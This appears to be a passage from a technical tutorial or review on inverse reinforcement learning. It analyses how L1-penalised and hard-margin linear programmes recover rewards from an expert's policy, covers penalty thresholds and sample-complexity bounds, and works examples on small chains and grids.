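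Values of λ from different papers are not always comparable. Choi and Kim, like *Inverse Optimization*, measure gaps in action-values. When the reward depends only on the state, these are γ times the gaps in next-state value, so with γ = 0.9, a λ of 2.7 in their version has the same effect as 3 in the version used here. Summing the gaps over more actions also makes the first term larger, so the same λ has less influence.

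### Why the L1 norm

Penalising the number of nonzero entries would directly favour a sparse reward. However, each entry's contribution to that count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the entry leaves zero, and linear constraints on continuous variables cannot reproduce the jump. One could solve a separate linear programme for every set of states that might have a reward, but the number of sets grows from eight for the chain to 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, for a 16 × 16 grid. Integer-programming software can often skip most of these combinations, but finding the sparsest solution to a general system of linear inequalities is NP-hard, and no known algorithm is fast in every case.

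The L1 norm comes from relaxing this count. To count the states with nonzero reward, we can give each state a variable z(s) that is either 0 or 1, require |R(s)| ≤ Rmax · z(s), and penalise the sum of the z(s). If z(s) can instead take any value between 0 and 1, its smallest allowed value is |R(s)|/Rmax, so with Rmax = 1 the minimum penalty is the L1 norm. The relaxed penalty no longer always favours the sparsest reward. For example, it is the same for a reward of 0.5 in each of two states as for a reward of 1 in one state.

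A sum of squares would turn the problem into a quadratic programme. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* gives such a programme for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. It minimises half the sum of the squared weights plus a penalty whenever the expert's action fails to beat another action by at least 1. Losing linearity is a minor drawback, because solvers handle convex quadratic programmes routinely. For anyone who wants a sparse reward, it is a more serious drawback that squares spread reward over many states.

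Adding a constant to every reward leaves the margins unchanged, so only the penalty determines the rewards' overall level. Subtracting 1/3 from each entry of (0, 0, 1) gives (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3), which lowers the sum of squares from 1 to 2/3 but raises the L1 norm from 1 to 4/3. In general, the sum of squares is smallest when the rewards average zero, and the L1 norm is smallest when their median is zero. A reward that is nonzero in only one state never averages zero, so a squared penalty cannot produce one unless the bound prevents the shift to a zero average.

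On the chain with λ = 3, the squared penalty gives approximately (−0.33, −0.30, 0.63), and the L1 penalty gives (0, 0, 1). Raising λ shrinks all three rewards under the squared penalty by the same factor, so none reaches zero. Under the L1 penalty, each unit by which the reward in state 2 drops below zero raises the summed margins by 1.8 but adds 3 to the penalty, so that reward stays at exactly zero.

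## How the penalty weight decides which states are rewarded

The observer has to choose λ before solving the penalised programme, and nothing in the expert's behaviour indicates what it should be. The chain is small enough to solve for every λ at once, so we can see how much the inferred rewards depend on this choice.

With Rmax = 1, the objective is −2R₁ − 1.8R₂ + 3.8R₃ − λ(|R₁| + |R₂| + |R₃|). No term contains more than one reward's product with another, so one can choose the three separately and check the Bellman inequalities afterwards. Lowering R₂ from 0 to −1 adds 1.8 to the summed margins and λ to the penalty, so it increases the objective only when λ is below 1.8. Raising R₂ above zero always decreases the objective, because it reduces the margins and adds to the penalty. By the same reasoning, R₁ is −1 when λ is below 2, and R₃ is 1 when λ is below 3.8. All the resulting rewards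 satisfy the inequalities.

| λ | Reward in states 1, 2, 3 | Summed margins | L1 norm | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.8 | −1, −1, 1 | 7.6 | 3 | 7.6 − 3λ |
| 1.8 to 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 5.8 | 2 | 5.8 − 2λ |
| 2 to 3.8 | 0, 0, 1 | 3.8 | 1 | 3.8 − λ |
| Above 3.8 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At exactly λ = 1.8, the first two rewards tie, as does every reward between them, such as (−1, −0.5, 1). A simplex solver returns one of the first two, while other solvers may return a reward between them.

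In any MDP, the L1 norm of the solution never rises as λ rises. Let R be the solution for λ and R′ the solution for a larger λ′, with summed margins M and M′ and norms N and N′. Since each solution is optimal for its own λ, M − λN ≥ M′ − λN′ and M′ − λ′N′ ≥ M − λ′N. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the margins gives (λ′ − λ)N ≥ (λ′ − λ)N′, so N ≥ N′.

The three non-zero rewards in the table describe only two different experts. Adding 1 to every entry of (−1, −1, 1) and then halving gives (0, 0, 1), so these two rewards are equivalent. The same steps turn (−1, 0, 1) into (0, 0.5, 1), which gives state 2 a higher reward than state 1, whereas (0, 0, 1) gives them the same reward. Whether λ lies between 1.8 and 2 determines which of the two experts the observer infers.

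Some compatible preferences do not appear at any λ. An expert with the reward (0.5, 0, 1), who prefers state 1 to state 2, also always goes right. Subtracting 0.5 from each entry and doubling gives the equivalent reward (0, −1, 1). The programme never returns this reward, because lowering R₁ adds more to the margins than lowering R₂ does, for the same penalty.

### A threshold for each state

The chain follows a simple rule. Let c(s) be the coefficient of state s in the summed margins. If each state has only one alternative action and the Bellman inequalities turn out not to restrict the answer, then the reward in s is

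- Rmax if c(s) is greater than λ,
- −Rmax if c(s) is less than −λ, and
- zero if c(s) is strictly between −λ and λ.

Each coefficient c(s) is the change in discounted visits to state s when an agent takes the expert's action once instead of the alternative, summed over all starting states. On the chain, going right adds a total of 3.8 visits to state 3 and removes 2 from state 1 and 1.8 from state 2. A state therefore gets a reward if the expert's actions make a large enough difference to how often the agent visits it.

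Because the total number of discounted visits is fixed, gains and losses cancel (here, 3.8 = 2 + 1.8). If only one state has a positive coefficient, it equals all the negative ones combined in size, so under the rule that state keeps its reward up to a λ at least as high as any other state does. This is why the method does well when the expert heads for a single destination. The same argument applies, with the signs reversed, to an expert who avoids a single state.

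The effect is stronger on longer chains. If the chain has n states and the expert still always goes right, the margins sum to 2(V(n) − V(1)), because the values of the states in between cancel. The last state's coefficient is then 2(1 − γⁿ⁻¹)/(1 − γ), and that of any earlier state s is −2γˢ⁻¹. With ten states and γ = 0.9, the last state's coefficient is about 12.25 and no other exceeds 2 in absolute value, so any λ strictly between 2 and about 12.25 gives a nonzero reward only to the last state.

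A λ that works in one environment can therefore be useless in another. With λ = 5, the programme finds the destination on the ten-state chain but returns zero reward on the three-state chain, although the two experts behave in the same way. The λ at which the reward jumps to zero also depends on the discount factor. On the three-state chain, it is λ = 2(1 + γ), which is 3.8 for γ = 0.9 and 3 for γ = 0.5.

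With several alternative actions per state, the coefficients are no longer fixed, because the objective counts only the gap to the best alternative, which can change with the reward. The rule then holds only over a range of rewards for which the best alternatives stay the same. If the objective instead sums the gaps to all alternatives, the coefficients are fixed.

### When an inequality restricts the answer

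The rule breaks down when the reward it gives would violate a Bellman inequality. To see this, suppose that moving from state 1 to state 2 fails half the time and leaves the agent where it was. Consider a different expert, who stays put at both ends of the chain and goes right from the middle. The inequalities for this expert are:

- State 1: 5R₁ − 0.5R₂ − 4.5R₃ ≥ 0
- State 2: −10R₁ + 10R₃ ≥ 0
- State 3: −R₂ + R₃ ≥ 0

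Adding them up gives coefficients of −5, −1.5 and 6.5. For a λ of 6, the rule would give (0, 0, 1). But an expert with that reward would leave state 1 and head for state 3, and this expert stays. Solving the full programme gives:

| λ | Reward in states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 to about 1.05 | 0.8, −1, 1 |
| About 1.05 to 2 | 0, −1, 1/9 |
| Above 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

For λ between 1.5 and 2, state 2 has a reward of −1 even though its coefficient is only 1.5 in absolute value. Lowering the reward in state 2 makes it less attractive to leave state 1, which allows a positive reward in state 3. When R₂ falls by 1, R₃ can rise by 1/9. Together, these changes add about 2.22 to the summed margins and 1.11 to the norm, so they increase the objective for any λ below 2.

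Under both non-zero rewards in the table, the inequality for state 1 holds with equality, so staying and leaving are equally good there. The two rewards are also equivalent to each other. In both, the reward in state 1, measured relative to state 2, is exactly 0.9 times the reward in state 3, where 0.9 is the discount factor. The expert's behaviour shows only that this ratio is between 0.9 and 1, and the programme picks the lower end, where staying in state 1 is only just optimal.

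Some arbitrary features of the answer change with λ, such as the ranking of states 1 and 2 for the expert who always goes right, so solving the programme for many values of λ reveals them. It would not reveal that the ratio is arbitrary, because the ratio is 0.9 for every λ that gives a non-zero reward.

Numbers like these arise because a unique solution to a linear programme is always a corner, and a corner in n dimensions requires at least n independent conditions to hold with equality. In the penalised programme, such a condition can be any of the following:

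- a reward equals zero,
- a reward equals Rmax or −Rmax,
- the expert's action ties with another action, or
- two other actions tie for best alternative.

So for every reward that is neither zero nor at the bound, there must be at least one tie. The size of a nonzero reward is weak evidence of how much the expert cares about a state, because it is usually the bound, which the observer chose, and otherwise the value that produces a tie.

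### Why the reward jumps to zero

On the chain, the reward in state 3 stays at 1 as λ rises to 3.8, then drops straight to 0. Ng and Russell describe the same behavior as a "phase transition", according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skanda Vaidyanath's review of their paper. The solution is bounded away from zero until λ reaches some λ₀, and is zero beyond it. Ng and Russell recommend a λ just below λ₀, which gives the simplest nonzero reward.

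The jump occurs because doubling a compatible reward doubles the objective and leaves the reward compatible. There are then two possibilities:

1. Some compatible reward has a positive objective. Scaling it up improves the objective further, and only the bound stops this. The solution must therefore have at least one reward equal to Rmax or −Rmax.
2. No compatible reward has a positive objective. Zero is then optimal.

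A small but non-zero solution is impossible, except when λ is exactly λ₀ and the two cases meet.

The objective is positive when a reward's summed margins exceed λ times its norm. This gives an exact expression for the threshold:

λ₀ = the largest ratio of summed margins to L1 norm among all compatible rewards other than zero.

On the original chain, (0, 0, 1) has the highest ratio, 3.8. The ratio is 2.9 for (−1, 0, 1) and about 2.53 for (−1, −1, 1). Scaling a reward doesn't change its ratio, so the threshold doesn't depend on Rmax.

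The summed margins are piecewise linear, so the solution stays the same until λ crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. In the lasso, a standard form of regression with an L1 penalty, coefficients instead shrink gradually to zero as the penalty weight increases. The lasso measures fit with a sum of squares, which flattens out near the best fit, so even a small penalty moves the solution a little. The Gradient's comparison with regularisation in supervised learning helps explain the purpose of the penalty but is a poor guide to how the solution changes with λ.

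Just below λ₀, the programme returns the compatible reward with the highest ratio of margin to norm, which is not always the sparsest. For the expert who stays put at both ends, (0, −1, 0) is compatible and nonzero in only one state, but its ratio is 1.5. The reward (0, −1, 1/9) has a ratio of 2, so the programme returns it at every λ from about 1.05 up to λ₀, and no λ gives the sparser reward.

### A formula for the threshold

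Zhu and colleagues give a formula for a value of λ at which zero becomes optimal:

λmax = inf ‖z‖∞, over all z in ∂J(0).

J is the sum of the margins with the sign reversed, because Zhu and colleagues minimise. ∂J(0) is its subdifferential at the zero reward, the set of slopes of all linear functions that equal J at zero and never exceed it. ‖z‖∞ is the largest absolute value in the list z, and "inf" means the smallest such number.

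If each state has one alternative action, J is linear, so the formula gives the largest absolute coefficient in the summed margins, which is 3.8 on the original chain.

With more alternatives, another linear programme computes λmax. Each alternative action in each state has a non-negative weight, and the weights in each state add up to 1. Multiplying each coefficient list Fₛₐ by its weight and adding the results gives one number per state. The programme chooses the weights that make the largest absolute value of these numbers as small as possible, and that smallest value is λmax.

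The proof of the formula leaves out the Bellman inequalities. Zhu and colleagues note that the zero reward always satisfies them, and then work out when zero is the best of all rewards, compatible or not. If zero is the best of all rewards, it is also the best compatible one, so zero is optimal whenever λ is at least λmax, as they claim. But zero may become the best compatible reward at a smaller λ, so the formula gives only an upper bound on λ₀.

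On the original chain, the formula's value equals the λ at which the jump occurs, because the reward with the highest ratio happens to be compatible. For the expert who stays put at both ends, the formula gives 6.5, the largest coefficient, but the jump occurs at λ = 2. An observer who set λ to 6, just below the formula's value, would recover only the zero reward and might conclude that no useful reward exists.

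The formula can easily be corrected by requiring the weights in each state to add up to at least 1, instead of exactly 1. Any weight beyond 1 penalizes violations of one of the Bellman inequalities, which the original formula leaves unpenalized. In the example, doubling the weight on the inequality for state 1 changes the summed coefficients from (−5, −1.5, 6.5) to (0, −2, 2). The largest absolute value is now 2, which is the true threshold.

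### Finding the threshold by bisection

In practice, Zhu and colleagues recommend searching for the threshold instead of calculating it. Their code uses bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval that should contain the threshold. The user supplies a lower and an upper limit for λ and a tolerance. The code then repeats these steps:

1. Solve the programme with λ halfway between the limits.
2. If the optimal objective is zero (within 10⁻⁶), λ is too large, so make it the new upper limit.
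3. If the objective is not zero and the limits are within the tolerance of each other, stop and return the current solution.
4. Otherwise, make λ the new lower limit.

On the original chain, with limits of 0 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, the code tries λ = 5, 2.5, 3.75, 4.375 and so on, and stops at the eighth attempt with λ ≈ 3.79 and the reward (0, 0, 1). Eight attempts on Zhu and colleagues' 16 × 16 grid would take about 13 seconds at the speed they report for a single solution. They save some of that time by declaring λ as a parameter, so CVXPY does not have to reprocess the whole problem for each new value.

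Bisection avoids the gap in the formula because each attempt solves the programme with its Bellman inequalities, but it has two other weaknesses. If the upper limit is below the threshold, the code converges to that limit and returns a non-zero reward without indicating that a larger λ would also have worked. If λ₀ is zero, the code never stops, because every attempt returns zero and lowers the upper limit, while the tolerance is checked only after a non-zero solution. This happens with the expert who shuttles between states 1 and 2 of the original chain, and with the chain that has the extra action "hop", which duplicates going right. Limiting the number of attempts would fix this second problem.

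The bisection code also differs from the main programme in requiring rewards to be non-negative. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhu and colleagues suggest this restriction for cases where the user already knows that the rewards are not negative. On the original chain, R₁ and R₂ have negative coefficients, so the optimum sets both to zero. The solution is (0, 0, 1) for every λ from 0 to 3.8, which means the restriction produces the sparse reward even without a penalty.

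Requiring non-negative rewards can also move the threshold. For the expert who stays put at both ends, it lowers the jump from λ = 2 to about 1.05, because the programme must use the rewards (0.9, 0, 1) instead of (0, −1, 1/9). The two are equivalent, but the first has a larger norm for the same margins. A λ tuned with the bisection code may therefore not be just below the jump in the main programme.

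### Tests on grids

Ng and Russell tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5's collection of code that reimplements their tests, describes the set-up. The agent starts in the lower-left square and heads for the upper-right square, which is absorbing (the agent can't leave it). It can move in the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The algorithm must recover the reward from the policy and the transition probabilities. Shaz-5 reports that the reimplementation came close to the true reward but gives no measure of how close.

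The Gradient reproduces two of Ng and Russell's figures. One shows a true reward with only one rewarded state, and the other shows that the inferred reward becomes simpler as λ increases. An L1 penalty favours sparse rewards like this one. The test therefore shows that the method can find a sparse reward when there is one, which is much easier than recovering an arbitrary reward.

Even in this favourable case, going up and going right are equally good along the diagonal from the start to the goal. A 2 × 2 grid shows how the programme breaks such ties. Suppose moves never fail, the agent stays where it is if it walks into a wall, and the upper-right square gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. From the lower-left square, the expert goes right and then up.

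Under the true reward, the expert's first move has a margin of zero because going up first would be just as good. The summed margins are 2 and the norm is 1. Giving the upper-left square a reward of −0.9 breaks the tie and raises the summed margins to 3.8 and the norm to 1.9, which improves the objective for any λ below 2. The solution also jumps to zero at λ = 2. For λ between 1 and 2, the programme returns 1 for the goal and −0.9 for the upper-left square, as if the expert had gone right to avoid that square. For λ below 1, it returns an even larger penalty on that square. No value of λ makes the true reward the unique solution, although no useful reward is sparser.

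It would help to specify in the programme that the expert considers both first moves equally good, but a single deterministic policy does not contain that information.

Zhu and colleagues tested the programme on a 16 × 16 grid, with λ = 2 and Rmax = 100. The agent has a 10 per cent chance of taking one of its five actions (four directions and staying put) at random, so the intended action happens 92 per cent of the time. The strictness of λ = 2 depends on the coefficients for this grid, and therefore on the discount factor, which the paper does not give.

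One of the two reported measures of success is the 94 per cent agreement between the expert's policy and the optimal policy under the inferred reward. The 6 per cent disagreement could come from ties or the solver's limited precision.

Ties are the more likely source of the mismatches, and numerical precision probably determines which action is chosen. A corner solution often makes the expert's action exactly as good as another one, as in state 1 for the expert who stays put. On a computer, the two values then differ by a tiny rounding error, so a program that picks the highest value may pick either action. An error that small doesn't change the choice where the expert's action is clearly better. One could test this by measuring how much worse the expert's action is in the mismatched states. If ties are responsible, the difference should be no larger than the solver's tolerance.

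Agreement between actions mostly shows whether the solver worked, and is poor evidence that the method has found the right reward. If ties count as matches, every compatible reward scores 100 per cent, including a constant reward, under which all actions tie.

The second measure compares the rewards directly. Zhu and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.85 between the true and the inferred reward. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two rewards, treated as vectors with one entry per state. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

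This measure is unaffected by scale, as it should be, but it changes when a constant is added to every state's reward. On the chain, (0, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) represent the same preferences but have a similarity of only 0.58. Zhu and colleagues display both rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which would remove the problem if they also computed the similarity from the rescaled rewards. Correlation would also avoid it, because it subtracts each reward's average first.

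Two rewards with a similarity of 0.85 can also lead to different behavior when the environment changes. On the chain, the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0.62, 0, 1) have this similarity, and both make always going right optimal. If state 3 were closed, an agent with the second reward would go to state 1, but an agent with the first would have no reason to.

Zhu and colleagues add that a random reward should score around 0, which is right for random rewards that are as often negative as positive. For random rewards between 0 and 1, the score depends on how sparse the true reward is. If only one of the 256 squares has a reward, a reward drawn uniformly at random scores about 0.05 on average, so 0.85 is an impressive result. If the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the grid, a random reward already scores about 0.75.

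## When the transition probabilities are estimated

So far the observer has known the transition probabilities exactly. In practice, observers usually have to estimate them by recording what happens after each action. The penalised programme then uses estimated inequalities, and its solution makes the expert's policy optimal in the estimated environment, which differs slightly from the real one.

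When the recovered reward leaves two actions tied, a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can make the expert's policy suboptimal in the real environment. In the earlier chain example, the expert stays put at both ends and goes right from the middle, and moves from state 1 to state 2 fail half the time. Now let going right from state 2 succeed 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leave the agent in state 2. An observer who knows everything else tries this move 100 times, sees 89 successes and estimates the probability at 0.89. With λ = 1.5 and Rmax = 1, the penalised programme returns about (0, −1, 0.125). In the estimated environment, states 1 and 2 then have exactly the same value, so staying in state 1 ties with moving right. In the real environment, the agent gets from state 2 to state 3 slightly sooner, which makes state 2 worth about 0.012 more than state 1, so an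 agent with this reward would leave state 1, where the expert stays.

Collecting more data doesn't solve this, because the tie breaks the wrong way whenever the estimate is below 0.9, and with a large sample that happens about half the time.

### A margin of at least 1 in every state

Komanduru and Honorio's hard-margin programme avoids such ties:

minimise Σ |R(s)|

subject to Fₛₐ · R ≥ 1 for every state s and every other action a.

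When the observer has only estimates of the transition probabilities, the estimated coefficients replace Fₛₐ. The number 1 only sets the scale of the rewards. The programme needs neither λ nor Rmax, and it rules out constant rewards. Komanduru and Honorio describe the programme as a kind of support vector machine, a standard method that separates groups of points by the widest possible gap.

With the estimate of 0.89, the hard-margin programme returns rewards of about (0, −2.9, 0.14) for the expert who stays put at both ends. The margin in state 1 is 1 under the estimated transition probabilities and 0.98 under the true ones, so the expert's policy is still strictly optimal in the real environment.

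However, the programme has no solution when some tie is unavoidable. In Ng and Russell's 5 × 5 grid, for example, all actions in the goal square tie under every reward, so one would have to drop the constraints for that square. Estimation makes unavoidable ties harder to notice, because two actions with identical effects will usually have slightly different estimated transition probabilities. The programme may then find a reward under which one action is better only because of estimation error.

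### The smallest norm is not always the sparsest

On the original chain, with the expert who always goes right and no estimation error, the three constraints are:

- State 1: −R₁ + 0.1R₂ + 0.9R₃ ≥ 1
- State 2: −R₁ − 0.9R₂ + 1.9R₃ ≥ 1
- State 3: R₃ − R₂ ≥ 1

The solution is (−0.1, 0, 1), with an L1 norm of 1.1. The vector (0, 0, 10/9) also satisfies all three constraints and has only one nonzero entry, but it is not the solution because its L1 norm is larger, at about 1.11.

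With the reward vector (0, 0, 1), the margin is exactly 1 in state 3 but only 0.9 in state 1, which is 0.1 too small. Lowering R₁ by 0.1 closes this gap and adds 0.1 to the norm. Raising R₃ can also close it, but each unit of R₃ adds only 0.9 to the margin in state 1, so R₃ must rise by about 0.11, which adds about 0.11 to the norm.

The sparser reward has the larger norm for every discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Its norm is 1/γ, and the other reward's norm is 2 − γ. With γ = 0.5, these are 2 and 1.5.

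The two rewards also imply different preferences. An expert with reward (−0.1, 0, 1) slightly prefers state 2 to state 1, while an expert with reward (0, 0, 1) cares only about state 3. On this chain, the penalised programme finds (0, 0, 1) for any λ between 2 and 3.8, so the variant that copes better with estimation error returns the less sparse reward.

### How much error the margin absorbs

Komanduru and Honorio measure how easy a problem is by a number β. A problem is β-separable, for a positive β, if some reward with an L1 norm of 1 has a margin of at least β in every state. Dividing the hard-margin solution by its L1 norm gives the reward with the largest possible β, which is 1 divided by that norm. On the chain, the norm is 1.1, so the largest β is 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

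Just below its threshold λ₀, the penalised programme returns the reward with the highest ratio of summed margins to norm. The hard-margin programme returns the reward with the highest ratio of the smallest margin to norm, so a large margin in one state can't make up for a tie in another.

Komanduru and Honorio prove that if every estimated coefficient is within ε of the true one, and ε is at most β/2, then the reward from the hard-margin programme makes the expert's policy optimal in the real environment. The proof uses Hölder's inequality, which implies that changing each coefficient by at most ε changes Fₛₐ · R by at most ε times the L1 norm of R.

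1. Take a reward with norm 1 and true margins of at least β. By Hölder's inequality, its estimated margins are at least β − ε.
2. Divide this reward by β − ε. Its estimated margins are now at least 1, so it satisfies the constraints of the estimated programme. Its norm is 1/(β − ε).
3. The programme returns the reward with the smallest norm, which is therefore at most 1/(β − ε).
4. The returned reward has estimated margins of at least 1. By Hölder's inequality again, its true margins are at least 1 − ε/(β − ε), which is at least zero when ε ≤ β/2.

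The same steps show that errors of at most β/3 leave true margins of at least 1/2.

A small L1 norm also limits the effect of errors in the coefficients, since the entries of the reward multiply those errors. Komanduru and Honorio say the norm has a "two fold role" because it promotes sparse rewards and also makes the guarantee possible. The guarantee doesn't depend on sparsity, however. The proof requires a small reward, but that reward may be nonzero in every state. The proof works equally well with the square root of the sum of squares in place of the L1 norm, as long as one measures the errors in each row of coefficients in the same way.

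### How many samples are enough

The limit of β/2 applies to the coefficients of the inequalities, but the observer estimates transition probabilities. An error in one probability affects the agent's expected visits at every later step. If each probability is within ε₁ of the truth, Komanduru and Honorio show that each coefficient is within

2ε₁ · ((d − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)²

of its true value, where d is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of the transition matrices. With γ = 0.9 and d = 2, this is 380 times ε₁.

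Combining the two results gives the sample bound in the conference version of the paper. For n states, k actions and a failure probability of at most δ, this many samples are enough:

m ≥ (64 / αβ²) · [((d − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)²]² · log(4nk/δ)

The number grows roughly with the square of d, with 1/β², and only logarithmically with nk. The earlier preprint has n in place of d. The bound assumes that

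- the observer knows the expert's policy exactly and estimates only the transition probabilities,
- the problem is β-separable, and
- every state can be reached from the starting state in one step with a probability of at least α.

Because of the last assumption, the bound that Komanduru and Honorio give as "on the order of" d² log(nk)/β² contains a hidden factor of at least n. The probabilities of reaching n different states in one step add up to at most 1, so α is at most 1/n. Read literally, the assumption also cancels the benefit of sparse rows, because the proof reaches all the states by a single action. The starting state's row for that action must therefore have n nonzero entries, which makes d equal to n. Observers who can start their samples in any state avoid this problem. The assumption fails on the three-state chain, since no single step leads from state 1 to state 3.

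The constants are large too. In the smaller of the paper's two experiments, n = k = 5, d = 5, γ = 0.1 and β is about 0.0032. For a 5 per cent failure probability, the three factors of the bound are 6.25 million/α, 2.99 and 7.6, and their product is about 1.4 × 10⁸/α. Since α is at most 1/5, the bound requires at least 700 million samples for an environment with 125 transition probabilities. For seven states and seven actions, it requires at least 1.4 billion.

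So the bound shows how the difficulty scales, but it is of little use for planning an experiment. It requires every transition probability in the smaller problem to be accurate to within about 0.0005, because it assumes that all errors combine in the worst way, which they seldom do. In the example with the estimate of 0.89, the probability is off by 0.01. The formula allows errors of up to 3.8 in the coefficients, but the largest actual error is about 0.012.

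Komanduru and Honorio offer a more practical check for a particular data set. The observer solves the programme, uses the number of samples to compute the largest plausible error ε in the coefficients, and compares the norm of the reward with 1/ε. If the norm is well below 1/ε, then with high probability the expert's policy is optimal for that reward in the real environment. By step 4 of the proof, a norm of at most 1/ε is enough. The check doesn't require β, which an observer with estimated dynamics can't compute exactly. But it still uses the worst-case formula for ε, so it will often fail to certify rewards for which the expert's policy is optimal.

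### Tests on random problems

Komanduru and Honorio compared the two programmes on 60 randomly generated MDPs, half with five states and five actions and half with seven of each. Each action led to a few states with high probability and to the rest with low probability. They checked that every problem was separable, so a reward with positive margins always existed. They then sampled trajectories with random actions, estimated the transition probabilities, and gave both programmes the same estimates. A trial counted as a success if the inferred reward made the expert's policy optimal under the true probabilities.

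The hard-margin programme succeeded in almost 100 per cent of trials once the number of samples passed the theoretically sufficient number. The penalised programme succeeded far less often, as did three other IRL methods tested on the seven-state problems: Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning, Bayesian IRL and Gaussian Process IRL. The sufficient number may be imprecise, because the discussion of the results gives only its order of growth, n² log(nk)/β². Without constants, this is about 8 million samples for the smaller problems and 19 million for the larger ones.

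I suspect that ties explain much of the penalised programme's poor results. Its solutions often include ties, and each has a roughly even chance of breaking the wrong way once the probabilities are estimated. Komanduru and Honorio do not report which λ they used, so this is hard to check. A λ so large that the programme returned the zero reward can't explain the failures, because the zero reward would have passed the test.

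The test is also strict in a way that suits the hard-margin programme. A trial fails if the policy chooses even a slightly worse action in a single state. With β around 0.003, even a reward chosen to favour the expert's actions may leave some alternatives almost as good, so a policy can fail the test while losing very little reward. Bayesian IRL and the other methods were not designed to match the expert's policy exactly, and they might do better if judged by the value of the resulting policy.

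### A lower bound

In their 2021 paper, Komanduru and Honorio instead ask how few samples are too few for any method. They construct a large family of problems with two actions. The expert's action leads to every state with equal probability, and the other action's transition probabilities differ slightly from these, in a different way in each problem. Each problem is paired with a reward that makes the expert's action optimal in that problem but in none of the others. Choosing the right reward therefore requires identifying which problem produced the data, and with too few samples the problems are hard to tell apart.

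For large n, any method fails at least half the time if the number of samples is below a bound of order n log n. A second version of the bound has order log n/(n²β²). In this construction, β must shrink at least as fast as 1/n^1.5 as n grows, so the second version does not fall despite the n² in its denominator. When β shrinks at exactly that rate, the two versions have the same order.

For seven states and β = 0.0032, the second version of the bound gives about 370 samples. Komanduru and Honorio tested the same five methods as before and found that all of them, including the hard-margin programme, succeeded less than half the time when the number of samples was near or below this bound. Success rates improved only well above it. The number of samples needed therefore lies between 370 and 1.4 billion, a range too wide to be of much use in choosing a sample size.

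### Continuous states and actions

Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, extend the hard-margin programme to states that form an interval. They write the reward as a weighted sum of standard functions, such as sines and cosines, and minimise the L1 norm of the weights. Each point of the interval has its own constraint, so they impose the constraints only on a fine grid and use part of the margin to cover the points in between. The sample bound grows with the number of functions in the same way that the finite-case bound grows with the number of states. Sparsity here means that few weights are nonzero, and such a reward can still be nonzero almost everywhere, as a single sine wave is.

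Kamoutsi and colleagues allow continuous actions as well. They also limit the L1 norm of the weights, but they impose the constraints at randomly drawn state-action pairs and minimise the largest violation. If no constraint is violated by more than ε, the expert's policy is not necessarily optimal but is within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of optimal, which is 101ε when γ = 0.99, as in their experiments.

The number of sampled constraints required by Kamoutsi and colleagues' bound grows exponentially with the combined dimension of the states and actions. They suggest that L1 regularisation could reduce this number, because a sparse solution has fewer weights to determine. They ran a test 1,000 times on a control problem with one-dimensional states and actions, and needed far fewer samples than the theory required.

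### Optimal policy, unknown reward

All these guarantees ensure that the expert's policy is optimal, or nearly so, under the inferred reward, but the inferred reward need not be close to the intended one. Suppose the expert on the chain has the reward (0.5, 0, 1) and so prefers state 1 to state 2. Even with unlimited data, the hard-margin programme returns (−0.1, 0, 1), which fully satisfies the theorem but reverses that preference.

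Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, call finding a single compatible reward "trivial" because the zero reward always succeeds in this sense. The hard-margin programme also requires positive margins, but many rewards have those too.

Later theory has therefore largely turned to estimating the whole compatible set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study problems that end after H steps, with S states, A actions and a simulator that the observer can query. They prove that any method needs on the order of

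(H³SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

samples to estimate the set to within ε, and that sampling all states and actions equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed data set, *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) estimates an inner and an outer set. The inner one contains the rewards that are compatible under every transition model the data leave open, and the outer one those that are compatible under at least one.

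An accurate estimate of the set shows the ambiguity that a single reward would hide, but it doesn't tell the observer which member is the expert's reward. Guarantees about the reward itself need further assumptions or different data. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the error in the reward for an expert who deliberately randomises between actions, but it measures that error against one reward chosen by a least-squares convention. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) prove sample guarantees for rewards that carry over to other environments, provided the observer watches the expert under several sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities.

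## Recorded trajectories and imperfect experts

An observer who knows the environment perfectly may still know little about the expert's policy. Usually the observer has only a record of the states the expert visited and the actions it took there. The record may omit many states, and the expert may have made mistakes. Ng and Russell deal with the missing states in their third algorithm but, as The Gradient notes, left suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later research.

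### A growing list of rival policies

The third algorithm works from trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. It searches for a reward under which the expert's recorded behaviour earns more than other policies do, instead of testing each action for optimality.

Choi and Kim restate the algorithm in detail. The observer first picks d features, functions φ that assign each state a number between 0 and 1. For a car, one feature might be its speed. The reward is a weighted sum of the features,

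R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s),

with every weight α between −1 and 1. The observer now has to find only d weights, however many states there are.

To estimate the expert's value, the observer adds up each feature along each trajectory, with the usual discounting, and averages the totals over all trajectories. The weighted sum of these averages is the estimated value. It is linear in the weights, so a linear programme can choose them:

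1. Pick a random policy and put it on a list of rivals.
2. Find the weights that maximise the sum of p(expert's value − rival's value) over all rivals on the list.
3. Compute an optimal policy for the resulting reward.
4. If this policy beats the expert by no more than a small ε, stop and return the reward. Otherwise add the policy to the list and go back to step 2.

(Choi and Kim print the subtraction in step 4 the other way round. With exact values, that would always stop the algorithm after one round, because the expert can't beat an optimal policy.)

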